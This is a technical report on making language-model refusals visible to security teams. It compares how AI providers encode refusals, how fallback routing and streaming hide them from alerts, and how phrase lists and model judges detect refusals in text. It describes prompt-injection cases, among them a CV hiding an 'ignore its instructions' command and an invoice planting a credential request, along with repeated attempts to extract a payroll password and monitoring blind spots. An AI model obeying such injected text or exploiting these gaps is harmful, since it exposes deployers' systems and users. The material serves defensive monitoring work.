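# Making Language Model Refusals Visible to Security Monitoring and Incident Response

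## What a model refusal is and why security teams rarely see it

A refusal occurs when an AI system declines a request. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, may decline because training steers them away from dangerous subjects, because a separate filter blocks the request before the model reads it, or because they cannot do the task. Companies now build these models into business software that can read internal documents and query internal systems. In such software, a refusal may be the first sign that someone is attempting misuse. The company's security staff often have no way to notice it, for reasons that have more to do with web infrastructure than with AI.

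In a hypothetical but ordinary case, someone uses a finance employee's account to ask the company's internal assistant for the administrator password to the payroll database. Over the next twelve minutes, they try five more times, asking for the configuration file that contains the password, then for an access token, then claiming to be the IT desk, and so on. The assistant declines every time. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts and starts the response to incidents, has six log lines, each with a time, an account name, the assistant's address and the number 200, the web's code for success.

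That number is an HTTP status code, a three-digit code that a web server includes in its reply. Under the HTTP standard, codes in the 200s mean that the server received, understood and accepted the request. Codes in the 400s indicate a fault in the request, and codes in the 500s indicate a fault in the server. If the account had asked a file server six times for a folder it had no right to open, the server would usually have replied with 403, the code for a server that "understood the request but refuses to fulfill it". Monitoring software can easily detect six of those replies in twelve minutes.

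Software reaches a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), sending a request in a fixed format and receiving an API response. The response has a status code outside its body. The body holds the text the model wrote and often a stop reason, a field that records why the model stopped generating. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, developer documentation for its Claude models, separates errors, where the service failed to process a request, from stop reasons, which belong to successful responses. When one of Anthropic's filters declines a request, the response counts as successful. Anthropic tells customers in *Handle streaming refusals* that monitoring built only on error rates "won't surface" such a refusal.

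The design is defensible because the service received the request, processed it and replied as intended. But a security tool that looks for failures will miss the refusal.

### From the user to the provider and back

The employee's request goes first to the application, which consists of the chat window and the code behind it. The deployer is the company that runs the application, and the provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The application can refuse the request under its own rules before sending anything to the provider. For example, it might check whether a finance account may use this assistant, or match the request against a list of forbidden topics. Only the application's own log can contain a record of such a refusal, because the provider never receives the request.

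If the request passes, the application adds its standing instructions for the model (the system prompt), perhaps attaches some documents, and sends everything on. Some companies route this traffic through a gateway, a checkpoint that handles every call to every model. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, lists what a gateway can capture for a security team: the user, the application, the model and its provider, the route, the HTTP status, the response time, the amount of text processed, the cost and the region. These fields make a good record of who used what, but none of them shows whether the model answered or refused. To find that out, the company also has to keep the prompts and responses.

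At the provider, an input classifier may screen the request next. This type of safety classifier is a separate model that looks for harmful content and can block it. Microsoft runs safety classifiers on its Foundry platform at up to four points. For any model, they can screen the user's input and the final output. For agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a database query or a web search, they can also screen what the agent proposes to send to a tool and what the tool returns. The deployer chooses the settings, and an agent's settings replace those of the underlying model instead of adding to them. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a check for violent content on input and output but none on tool calls, so whatever passes between the agent and its tools isn't scanned. A deployer can also set a model's filter to annotate content without blocking it, which produces a detection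 but no refusal.

The model itself can also decline in its own words. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models complied fully or partly 21% of the time. In 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and the caller got an API error. In the rest, more than three quarters of the 3,200 responses, the models declined or sidestepped the request in ordinary prose. A classifier had labelled every prompt unsafe, so these proportions can't be assumed to hold for an office assistant. Still, a team that counted only the API errors in that experiment would have missed nearly all the refusals.

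An output classifier can also stop the model partway through an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard any partial output, but the user may have already read it if the application shows text word by word.

Providers report these events differently. Microsoft returns an error when its filter blocks a prompt, but marks the response with a stop reason when the filter removes part of the output. Anthropic's classifier refusals are returned as successful responses in both cases.

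The response then returns to the application, which determines what the employee sees. Even if the provider sent an error, the application can catch it and show a polite message on a normal page, and the employee-facing web server logs another 200. Some applications hide the refusal entirely through fallback, which automatically retries a refused request on another model. Anthropic offers this as a setting. The employee gets an answer in one round trip, and for about an hour afterwards the service may send later turns of the conversation straight to the second model, so no new refusal occurs. The response includes a record of the switch that developers can check.

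The provider, the deployer and the SOC each end up with different information. The provider may have a record of the policy category that the request triggered, but it deals with the deployer as its customer and may not know which employee was typing. The deployer's application can link the request to a person, while the SOC has only the six HTTP 200 status codes.

### What the security team works from

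A log is the running record a program keeps of what it did. A large company has thousands of logs in different formats and sends the important ones to security information and event management (SIEM) software, which searches them and raises an alert when something matches a rule or departs from normal activity. A person in the security operations center (SOC) then has to look at the alert.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes two ways alerting can fail: false positives, which are alerts raised when nothing is happening, and false negatives, where something happens and no alert is raised. In the guide's example, a company collects logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that manage user accounts, and so has a "blind spot" covering the other two. An AI assistant whose refusals never enter the SIEM creates a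 similar blind spot. It is slightly worse because the assistant still appears in the logs and seems to be working normally.

Some refusals may not belong in the SIEM. The same guide warns that teams more often collect too much than too little. Too many false positives cause alert fatigue, in which analysts miss real attacks or get to them late. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends cheaper storage for logs that don't help identify threats. Whether refusals belong in the SIEM therefore depends on how often they point to an attack.

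Incident response begins once an alert looks real. It is the work of finding out what happened, containing it and restoring whatever it damaged. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes events from incidents. An event is any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. The guide's definition of an incident, taken from a 2014 US law, is narrower but covers more than successful break-ins. It includes a violation, or an imminent threat of one, of a security or acceptable-use policy. The six requests for a payroll password could therefore amount to an incident even though no password left the system. The guide adds that deciding whether an incident has occurred often takes further analysis, and six log lines that show only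 the code 200 don't contain the information an analyst would need.

### Four things a refusal can mean

An incident responder needs to know what caused a refusal as well as that it occurred. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) defines a refusal as a yes-or-no judgement on the system prompt, the input and the output together. It treats whether the model *should* have refused as a separate judgement, based only on the system prompt and the input, and sets it aside because it is an ethical question. Neither judgement identifies the cause. There are four main possible causes, and all of them fit the finance account.

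A hostile user is the most obvious explanation for the six requests. Tenable (2026), a security company announcing a product that detects refusals, is concerned with malicious employees and outsiders using compromised accounts. It argues that a refusal doesn't stop a determined person and mostly prompts them to try again with different wording, and the six requests look just like that. Tenable calls refusals a "high-fidelity" signal. The research it describes involved sending models thousands of risky prompts and studying how they declined. That is a sound way to learn what refusals look like, but it can't measure what share of the refusals in a working office come from attackers.

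The hostility may instead come from something the model read. Prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in material the model will process, such as a document, an email or a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. David C explains that this works because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. If the finance employee asked six innocent questions about a supplier's invoice, and the invoice contained a hidden instruction to fetch credentials, the assistant was right to decline, but the name in the log would belong to the victim, who did nothing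 wrong. Microsoft lists user prompt attacks and indirect attacks as separate risks, so at least some classifiers are designed to distinguish them.

The system may also have misread a harmless request. Perhaps the employee was locked out before the monthly payroll run and wanted to know how to reset their own password. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate cybersecurity work and beneficial life-sciences work can both trigger its classifiers. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it warned that git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that label versions of code, could trigger the filters because they resemble ciphers. One of Anthropic's categories covers requests for the model's internal reasoning, and a developer can cause refusals for users who typed nothing unusual by including a "reasoning" field in the output format. A security alert on any of these refusals would be a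 false positive.

The last candidate is a task the model cannot do. An assistant with no connection to the password store may reply that it can't provide the password, which reads much like a refusal on principle. von Recum and colleagues built their taxonomy of 16 categories around this split between "cannot" and "should not", and they let several categories apply to one reply. Tenable tries to screen out such cases, which it calls "functional gaps", and gives the example of a user who asks a text-only model for a video. The model's own explanation is of limited help because the reason it gives may not be the real obstacle. Li and colleagues sort refusals by the reason given (none, inability, policy or ethics), and they define inability as a *claimed* lack of capability.

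These causes call for different responses. A stolen account needs locking, a poisoned invoice needs removing from wherever else it has spread, an over-cautious filter needs adjusting, and a missing connection should go to the help desk. A responder who guesses wrong may suspend the victim of an attack and leave the poisoned invoice in circulation.

### The question and four answers

David C advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and failed tool or API calls may reveal its early stages. Refusals seem worth logging for the same reason, but many are not technically failed calls. A team that followed the advice by collecting only errors would miss the six requests.

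Should models and the services around them emit structured signals when they refuse a request or detect something suspicious, and who should receive those signals? A structured signal has fixed fields that a program can read without interpreting prose. Much of the disagreement is over three factual questions: how often a refusal means an attack, whether visible refusals help attackers, and whether anyone acts on the logs. People who weigh these questions differently arrive at four answers.

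- Tell the deployer, because it can identify the user and act on the account; this is the premise on which Tenable sells its detector and on which Pearcy (2025), writing for the security company HiddenLayer, presents refusal monitoring as an early warning.
- Keep the detail with the provider, which can compare attempts across many customers and need not show attackers which filter they tripped.
- Keep a record that outsiders can check, so that auditors and regulators don't have to take either company's word for what its systems refused.
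- Do not alert on refusals at all, because too many have innocent causes and analysts' time is better spent on what an AI system actually did.

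## How AI services report a refusal to the calling software

Providers have no common way of telling an application that they have refused its request. Some send a successful response with a special value in one field, others send an error, and several do either, depending on when the refusal happens. A search that finds one provider's refusals will often find nothing after the application's owner switches to another provider, and nobody gets a warning that the search has stopped working.

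### Anthropic's refusal fields

When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers declines a request, the stop reason in the response is "refusal", and a second field, `stop_details`, gives the particulars. Most APIs write their responses in JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with its value. Cut down to the relevant fields, a refusal looks like this:

```json
{
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
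    "type": "refusal",
    "category": "cyber",
    "explanation": "(a sentence for the user)"
  },
  "content": []
}
```

The empty `content` list means that the classifier acted before the model wrote anything.

Anthropic uses five refusal categories. "cyber" covers requests that could enable harm such as malware, "bio" covers dangerous laboratory methods and similar biological risks, and "general_harms" covers other parts of Anthropic's usage policy. "frontier_llm" covers requests that could help someone build a competing AI model, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. "reasoning_extraction" covers attempts to get the model to include its internal reasoning in its answer. These last two seem to protect Anthropic's business more than the customer's, and a SOC probably has little use for them.

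The safest way to detect a refusal is to check the stop reason. The category can be null (empty) when a refusal doesn't match any named area, and Anthropic describes null as a normal and permanent value, so a rule that looks only for the five names will miss some refusals. Searching the `explanation` field is less reliable still. Anthropic warns that its wording isn't stable and tells developers to display it rather than parse it, so a rule that looks for the phrase "cyber harm" could fail if Anthropic changes the wording.

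All five categories identify the subject of a refused request but not the user's purpose. A "cyber" refusal in a software company's logs could come from an intruder or from an engineer testing the company's defences.

Anthropic lists three kinds of refusal, and classifier refusals are only one of them. A request that fails Anthropic's input or copyright checks gets an error with a status code in the 400s. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text with no code attached. The six requests for the payroll password would probably be refused this way. Nobody asked for malware or an exploit, so the cyber classifier may well have let them through and left the model to decline. The company could collect every field in the sample above and still have no record of these refusals.

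### OpenAI, Azure, Gemini and Bedrock

OpenAI has a field for refusals too, which it added for a different reason. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* is a guide to a feature that makes a model answer in a format the developer specifies, such as a form with a name and a date. A refusal doesn't fit the form, so OpenAI gave it a field of its own. In the Responses API, one of OpenAI's two main interfaces, it appears as a type of content:

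```json
{
  "role": "assistant",
  "content": [
    {"type": "refusal", "refusal": "I can't help with that."}
  ]
}
```

In the other interface, Chat Completions, the message has a `refusal` field. In both interfaces, the refusal includes a prose explanation but no category. The guide's main text attributes these refusals to the model, while a comment in its sample code attributes them to OpenAI's safety system, so the field doesn't show which of the two declined. If a filter cuts off an answer partway, the stop reason is "content_filter" instead.

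OpenAI rejects other prompts with an error. In August 2025, a user posted one of these errors in the forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* The error had the code `invalid_prompt`, the type `invalid_request_error`, and a message that OpenAI had flagged the prompt as a possible breach of its usage policy.

A newer code, `cyber_policy`, has two meanings. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that customers normally get it after suspicious traffic has passed a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily revoked access to the model. For customers with zero data retention, an arrangement that limits what OpenAI stores, the code can also mean that OpenAI blocked that particular request. An analyst needs to know which meaning applies, because after a revocation a harmless request fails in the same way as a hostile one. The revocation can cover a whole organisation if the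 organisation doesn't label its end users.

OpenAI also returns errors that have little to do with the content of the latest prompt. It sends an "identifier blocked" error to end users it has already cut off. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that can stop an agent when the agent's actions may not match the user's instructions. The application then gets status 403 with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. OpenAI cautions that such a flag doesn't prove that the user broke a rule, so a team that files this code under user misuse will sometimes blame the wrong party.

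Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and adds its own filters. It uses the value `content_filter` both in the error for a blocked prompt and as the stop reason for blocked output, and it includes the category that triggered the block. The categories for text are hate and fairness, violence, sexual content, self-harm, protected material, and user prompt injection attacks (jailbreaks), in which a user tries to persuade the model to ignore its rules. The jailbreak category is the most useful to a SOC because it identifies an attack technique, while the others, like Anthropic's categories, identify subjects.

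Google's Gemini models report a block in one of two places. According to Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, a response contains no candidates (Google's word for answers) only when something was wrong with the prompt, and the reason is then in `promptFeedback`. If the filter blocks an answer, the reason is in that candidate's `finishReason`. A rule that reads only `finishReason` therefore misses every blocked prompt, because there is no candidate to hold the field. Google's reasons for blocking a prompt are broad (safety, a blocklist, prohibited content, and other). The finish reasons are more varied, and some are unrelated to security. *Gemini.Types.Enums.FinishReason*, from the documentation of the third-party library GeminiEx, lists copyright problems and unsupported languages alongside safety blocks.

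It's less clear which status code Gemini uses. According to a reply in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, blocked requests return status 200, with the reason in the body. But in July 2026, the user who started *Unable to Access Gemini Omni Flash Preview Using Gemini API Key* posted a 400 error with the code `invalid_request` for a prompt that Google had blocked over "sensitive words". Forum posts are weak evidence, but these two suggest that deployers should test each Gemini model they use.

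Amazon's Bedrock service gives customers access to models from several companies and lets them add guardrails, which are filters that the deployer configures. A deployer can define its own forbidden topics. In AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the example is an assistant that won't discuss heavy metal music. A company worried about its payroll system could define a topic for credential requests in the same way. A blocked request would then produce something like this:

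```json
{
  "stopReason": "guardrail_intervened",
  "trace": {
    "topics": [
      {"action": "BLOCKED", "name": "Credential requests"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The real trace has several more layers. Of the formats here, this one comes closest to giving the payroll case a useful code, but only if someone anticipated the topic.

Bedrock returns the stop reason `guardrail_intervened` both when the guardrail blocks content and when it only masks a name or an email address in an otherwise normal answer. The deployer can distinguish the two only by turning on the trace, which contains the unmasked values. AWS advises customers to treat the trace as sensitive data and keep it out of ordinary logs. A sensible compromise would be to copy only the action and the topic name into the security log.

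The guardrail in that setup also does not check what the application's tools return. If the assistant fetched the poisoned invoice through a tool, the hidden instruction would get past the guardrail without triggering a signal.

### What gateways add

A gateway can convert these formats into one, but it may also add its own refusals. OpenRouter, which offers many providers' models through a single API, returns 403 both when its own filters block a request and when a provider rejects one on policy grounds, because, it says, in both cases "the request was understood and declined". When a provider delivers a refusal as a finished response, as Anthropic does, OpenRouter still returns a success status, but in Chat Completions format it changes the stop reason from "refusal" to "content_filter".

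WSO2, which sells gateway software, uses a status code outside the HTTP standard. Its *Guardrail Error Response* sets 446 as the default whenever a guardrail blocks something. The response body contains an internal code, 900514, and the guardrail's name. Customers can add further fields, including one that records whether the problem was in the user's request or the model's response, which would help an investigator.

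The table sets the formats side by side. The last column shows whether a monitor that counts only HTTP errors would include the event.

| Service and event | HTTP status | Field to read | Category given | Adds to the error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, classifier refusal | 200 | `stop_reason: "refusal"` | Five names, or null | No |
| Anthropic, failed input or copyright check | 400s | Error body | None for policy area | Yes |
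| Refusal in ordinary text | 200 | None | None | No |
| OpenAI, refusal field | 200 | `refusal`, or content of type `refusal` | None | No |
| OpenAI, output cut off by filter | 200 | `content_filter` as stop reason | None | No |
| OpenAI prompt rejection | Error | `invalid_prompt` | "Usage policy" only | Yes |
| OpenAI, cyber safeguards | Error, sometimes mid-stream | `cyber_policy` | Cybersecurity | Not if mid-stream |
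| OpenAI, agent stopped | 403, or an error mid-stream | `misalignment_policy_violation` | Agent's conduct | Not if mid-stream |
| Microsoft Azure, blocked prompt | 400 | `content_filter` as error code | Risk category | Yes |
| Microsoft Azure, blocked output | 200 | `content_filter` as stop reason | Risk category | No |
| Google Gemini, blocked prompt | Usually 200 | `promptFeedback` | Broad reason | Usually not |
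| Google Gemini, blocked answer | 200 | `finishReason` | Broad reason | No |
| AWS Bedrock, guardrail | 200 | `guardrail_intervened` | In the trace | No |
| OpenRouter, policy block | 403, or 200 once the provider has accepted | `error_type` | Which mechanism declined | Only if 403 |
| WSO2, guardrail | 446 | `900514` | Name of guardrail | Yes |

### Should a refusal count as a success or an error?

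A common argument for reporting a refusal as a success is that it prevents pointless retries. Software often repeats a failed call automatically, and Anthropic notes that sending a refused request to the same model again usually produces another refusal. This is a good reason to avoid HTTP status codes in the 500s, which suggest a temporary server fault. The argument is weaker for codes in the 400s, because standard client libraries don't automatically retry most requests that fail with them, though hand-written code may retry after any error.

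The stronger argument for reporting refusals in a successful response is that a web server sends the status code before the body and can't change it afterwards. OpenRouter sends its 200 as soon as the provider accepts the request, before the model has produced any text. If a filter stops the answer three sentences in, the service can report it only in the body. A provider that wants one format for early and late refusals therefore has to use a successful response with a special field. OpenAI and Microsoft use errors for some early refusals, so their customers have to look for two formats.

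Returning a refusal as an error can also disrupt a service for its users. In *Azure OpenAI content filter 400 errors*, the developers of a vaccination information line complained that filter errors kept breaking their service, which they wanted to give a safe reply instead. Their application could have caught the error, so the fault isn't entirely Microsoft's. But if a developer forgets to handle refusals, a refusal returned as a success will usually do less damage than one returned as an error.

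Reporting refusals as errors, however, lets a security team count them with tools it already owns. WSO2 makes this argument for its 446 status code, noting that a technically valid 200 response can still break an organisation's safety rules. If every refusal came back as a 403, as some of OpenRouter's do, the SOC would see the payroll requests as it would see six attempts to open a locked folder.

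Refusals share their error codes with many other problems. OpenAI's *Error codes* attributes its "bad request" error to a malformed request or a missing parameter, and advises developers to look for typos and formatting mistakes. OpenRouter's *Error handling* explains that, in one of its interfaces, `invalid_prompt` also covers requests that are too long for the model and requests that are simply invalid. OpenRouter also returns 403 when a customer's budget runs out. A SOC that alerted on all of these errors would also receive alerts for formatting mistakes and exhausted budgets.

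Even a correctly coded policy block may come from harmless work. In June 2026, dw-eastwind's *Azure OpenAI API* (2026) reported that Azure's filter had blocked a routine product search in a system that prepares quotations for industrial safety equipment. The following month, OpenAI's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) recorded an incident on OpenAI's own service that took 85 minutes to resolve. Customers who treated `invalid_prompt` as a sign of attack would have mistaken the surge in errors for malicious activity.

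A few refusals would also barely change the overall error rate. Suppose the company's assistant makes 5,000 model calls a day and 50 fail for ordinary reasons, an error rate of 1%. If the six payroll refusals arrived as errors, the rate would rise to 1.12%, too small an increase to trigger any sensible alert threshold. To find them, someone has to write a rule that groups refusals by account, and that rule can read a field in the response body as easily as a status code.

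Reporting refusals as successes therefore seems the better design for a service that streams its answers, as long as a distinct field marks the refusal and the deployer logs that field. The logging requirement is demanding because existing monitoring picks up a new error code automatically but doesn't record a new field until a developer decides to collect it.

### When another model answers

Fallback, which switches a refused request to a second model, makes that field harder to find. Developers can let Anthropic choose the second model or name up to three themselves. Only a classifier refusal triggers the switch, not an overloaded server.

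Suppose the person using the finance account gives up on asking for the password and asks for a program that will guess it. The application sends the request to Claude Fable 5 with fallback turned on. A classifier declines it under "cyber". Anthropic's API then runs the same request on Claude Opus 4.8, which writes a reply and finishes normally. The application gets one response:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-4-8",
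  "stop_reason": "end_turn",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "fallback",
      "trigger": {"type": "refusal", "category": "cyber"},
      "to": {"model": "claude-opus-4-8"},
      "from": {"model": "claude-fable-5"}
    },
    {"type": "text", "text": "(Opus's reply)"}
  ],
  "usage": {
    "iterations": [
      {"model": "claude-fable-5", "type": "message"},
      {"model": "claude-opus-4-8", "type": "fallback_message"}
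    ]
  }
}
```

When a fallback model answers after a refusal and finishes normally, the stop reason is "end_turn" and `stop_details` is null. A rule that checks only those two fields will record an ordinary conversation. The evidence of the refusal is in the fallback block, which gives the category, and in `usage.iterations`, which lists each model that ran. These show that a second model, Opus, replied, but someone has to read the reply to learn whether it helped or also declined, because a refusal in ordinary text would also end with "end_turn".

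Suppose the person then rewords the request five more times in the same conversation. Under what Anthropic calls sticky routing, the API can send those turns straight to Opus. Fable never runs on them, so there is no fallback block. The log has one refusal followed by five apparently normal answers. An alert set for six refusals in twelve minutes would not fire, even though the person made six attempts.

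Each of those later turns has a `fallback_message` entry for Opus in `usage.iterations` and no entry for Fable, even though the application requested Fable. Monitoring can detect this mismatch only if the log records both the model requested and the model that answered. Anthropic also warns that the routing is best-effort, so the service may try Fable again at any time and produce another refusal.

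Without fallback, the refusal count can instead be too high. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the offending turn after a refusal, because a conversation that still contains it will keep producing refusals. If the application doesn't do this, one bad message followed by five harmless ones could produce six refusals. An agent that hands work to subagents can also generate several refusals from a single turn. The number of refusals depends heavily on how the developer built the application, so a threshold that works for one assistant may be useless for another.

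A gateway can also hide refusals, even if a company has turned off Anthropic's fallback. OpenRouter, for example, may move a refused request to another model before returning any output, if the customer's routing settings allow it.

### What a detection rule has to read

For Anthropic's models, a rule that catches classifier refusals has to check three things in each response:

- A stop reason of "refusal" means that the last model to run declined, including when every model in a fallback chain declined.
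- A fallback block means that one model declined and another took over, and its `trigger` field holds the category of the refusal.
- A `fallback_message` entry with no entry for the requested model means that an earlier refusal in the conversation is still deciding where requests go.

The rule should apply only to responses. Developers have to send the fallback block back to Anthropic in the conversation history, so searching logged requests would find the same refusal again at every later turn.

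Anthropic recommends logging one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a fallback model, then alerting on the gap between the two counts. The gap measures how many refused requests went unanswered, which is useful to a product team. A security team needs the count of refusals and the accounts behind them, because if the fallback model answers every refused request, an attacker can trigger refusals repeatedly without widening the gap.

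Streaming, in which the application receives the answer piece by piece, changes where the evidence of a refusal appears. Anthropic sends the stop reason and `stop_details` in a `message_delta` event after the answer's text. If the model changes mid-answer, the model name in the first event is out of date, and a log that copies it will attribute the whole answer to Fable. OpenAI sends the text of a refusal as its own type of event, and `cyber_policy` errors can appear among the other events. Bedrock sends the stop reason and the trace in separate events. A logger that saves only the visible text will not record any of these details.

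When the application doesn't stream responses, Anthropic discards any text the first model, Fable, wrote before a mid-answer refusal. The response then looks as if the classifier had acted immediately. Only the count of output tokens (the small pieces of text in which providers measure usage) in `usage.iterations` shows that Fable had started to answer.

In a batch job, a company submits many requests together and collects the results later. Anthropic marks a refused item as "succeeded", with "refusal" as its stop reason. If classifiers decline 300 requests in a batch of 10,000, a report that counts only result types could still show 10,000 successes. Batches don't support fallback, so asking for it produces an "errored" result, which points to a configuration mistake.

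A rule written around Anthropic's stop-reason values may also stop working when a company buys the same model from another provider. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists nine stop reasons for streamed responses in Bedrock's Converse API, including `content_filtered` and `guardrail_intervened` but not `refusal`.

### From unmarked text to coded categories

Most of these codes are recent. OpenAI added its refusal field with Structured Outputs in August 2024. In early September, *Add refusal* (qhenkart, 2024) proposed supporting the field in one client library, and the maintainers merged the change a week later. Anthropic introduced the "refusal" stop reason with its Claude 4 models in May 2025, but developers using its toolkit for building agents still had to turn on streaming and scan the events to find a refusal. By March 2026, Anthropic had added the stop reason to the toolkit's final result,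 where it appears even if the run ended in an error, such as reaching its limit on turns. The current version of server-side fallback dates from July 2026.

OpenAI's formats changed over the same months. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, a reference page that sets out the fields of a response, listed 18 error codes. These included `invalid_prompt` and, among codes for oversized and unreadable images, `image_content_policy_violation`, but not `cyber_policy`. The error object had two fields, a code and a message. By November, *Cancel a response* listed five fields for the error object, including one for misalignment, and a response could include moderation results if the developer had requested them. A detection rule based on the May version would have needed checking by November.

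The codes have become more specific, but each provider defines its own, and there is no cross-provider standard. OpenRouter's `error_type` comes closest to one. Its values are the same across the three API formats OpenRouter supports, and the error can also include the original provider's name and code. However, it is one company's scheme, and it doesn't cover refusals returned as finished responses.

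A company that buys from two providers therefore has to write its own translation between their refusal categories, which don't match one to one. Anthropic's "cyber" describes the subject of a request, while Azure's jailbreak category describes a method, and a single prompt could belong to both. If the company logs both as "refused", an analyst can't distinguish a question about malware from an attempt to defeat the model's rules. Keeping the provider's original value next to the common label preserves that distinction with little extra work.

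## Finding refusals in the text a model writes

The assistant probably refused the six payroll requests in ordinary sentences. If so, a program can find those refusals only by analyzing the wording.

A refusal detector is a program that takes the model's reply, sometimes together with the request, and decides whether the reply is a refusal. It does not judge whether the request was harmful. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for evaluating safety risks in AI applications, describes three kinds: a list of typical phrases, a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, and a smaller model trained for the task. They differ enormously in cost, but the differences in what they count as a refusal cause more trouble.

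### Phrase matching

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, studied a game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Some of the game's defences were just instructions to the model, which returned no code when it declined, so the researchers searched its replies for telltale phrases. Shortened, and without the phrases specific to the game, their rule looks like this:

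```python
starts = ("sorry", "i'm sorry", "i'm really sorry",
          "i apologize", "my apologies", "i do not", "i cannot",
          "i can't assist", "i can't provide",
          "i'm not able to provide")
anywhere = ("if you have any other non-malicious request",
            "is illegal and unethical")

text = reply.lower()
is_refusal = (text.startswith(starts)
              or any(phrase in text for phrase in anywhere))
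```

The rule ignores capitalization and mainly checks how the reply begins. It takes almost no computing power, and an analyst can see which phrase triggered it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching as reproducible and cites an earlier comparison in which it came close to the judgement of three human annotators. The comparison used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, 250 of which are harmless but sound dangerous.

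Phrase matching did much worse on a wider range of models. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 hand-labelled replies from 32 models. The list found 53 of the 94 refusals and missed 41, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. It flagged only four replies that weren't refusals. A match was therefore good evidence of a refusal, but the lack of a match was only weak evidence against one.

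The gap was even wider in *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), where matching opening phrases identified 53.5% of a set of replies as refusals and WildGuard, an open model trained to recognise refusals and harmful content, identified 97.5%. A team relying on phrases might think its assistant had started refusing less often when only the wording of its refusals had changed.

Phrase lists also produce false positives. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer medical and legal questions only for authorised users, and needed to detect when a model had refused. They found phrase filters inadequate because a reply might begin "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and then give the advice. A filter that searches for "sorry" counts this reply as a refusal. Pfister and colleagues' list contains "i'm sorry" but not "i am sorry", so it lets that sentence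 through but would count the same reply as a refusal if the model used the contraction.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used more flexible patterns, which can each match several wordings. The patterns matched the majority judgment of human annotators on 80% of replies and flagged more refusals than the annotators did. A list of patterns may therefore undercount or overcount refusals, and a deployer can't tell which without checking some replies by hand.

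A list that works for one model may also fail on another. In *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) sent 510 harmful or otherwise unsuitable prompts to each of nine models. The GPT models tended to begin refusals with "I'm sorry, but", Claude 3 with "I apologize" and Llama 3 with "I cannot". Three openings accounted for 93% of Claude 3's refusals, but the other models varied more. These models are old now, and their successors phrase refusals in their own ways. A list that contains "can't" with a straight apostrophe will also miss the same word with a curly one unless the program first converts curly apostrophes to straight ones, as *The Tokens Strike Back* did.

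Future AGI's commercial tool *Is Refusal* searches the whole reply for phrases such as "i can't" and "as an ai", and treats empty text as a refusal. The empty-text rule would catch an Anthropic classifier refusal with an empty `content` list, but it would also mislabel an answer lost to an application fault as a refusal. The product's overview gives no accuracy figure.

### Asking another model to judge

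A language model used as a judge can consider what follows an apology. Saha and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 the user's request and the reply, and asked whether the reply was a refusal, yes or no. They told it to say no if the reply attempted an answer, even an incorrect one. This rule correctly avoids counting sympathetic medical advice as a refusal, but it also doesn't count replies that answer half the request and decline the other half.

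Other researchers treat partial answers differently. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate class for replies that comply but include a disclaimer or elements of refusal. The judge in *PL-Guard* (2026) returns structured data with a short rationale and one of four classes: compliance, partial refusal, refusal or unclear. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) count a reply as a refusal if the assistant says it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked, even if it then does it.

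All of these definitions are reasonable for their experiments, but the four-class version seems best for a security log. If someone asks for a configuration file and the assistant supplies everything except the password, an analyst needs to know about both the refusal and the disclosure, and a yes-or-no label would record only one of them.

Judges also differ in what they read. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B received only the reply and the question "Is this text a refusal?" The researchers asked twice and counted a refusal if either answer was yes. They found this better than keyword matching for removing failed edits from a dataset. A reply such as "That's a matter for the payroll team" is harder to classify without the request, since it could be a refusal or the correct answer to a question about who approves overtime.

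Judges agree with people fairly well. Li, Liu and colleagues had three annotators check 500 of GPT-4o's verdicts and found 96.4% agreement on a four-way label. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), the majority vote of three automatic detectors matched the human majority on 45 of 50 replies. In the other five, the detectors found a refusal and the human majority didn't, but the annotators had split two to one each time. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of the remaining errors are on replies that people also disagree about.

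Checking replies with a language model costs much more than phrase matching. In 2024, von Recum and colleagues estimated about $10 per 1,000 replies for GPT-4o, assuming a long prompt with worked examples. At that rate, checking the payroll company's 5,000 daily model calls would cost $50 a day. A shorter prompt or a cheaper model would cost less.

Another way to save money is to run phrase matching first and send only the unmatched replies to a judge. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, phrase matching classified about 72% of replies, which means most of the replies in that study were refusals. In an ordinary office, however, nearly every reply is an answer and matches no phrase, so the judge would still have to read almost all of them.

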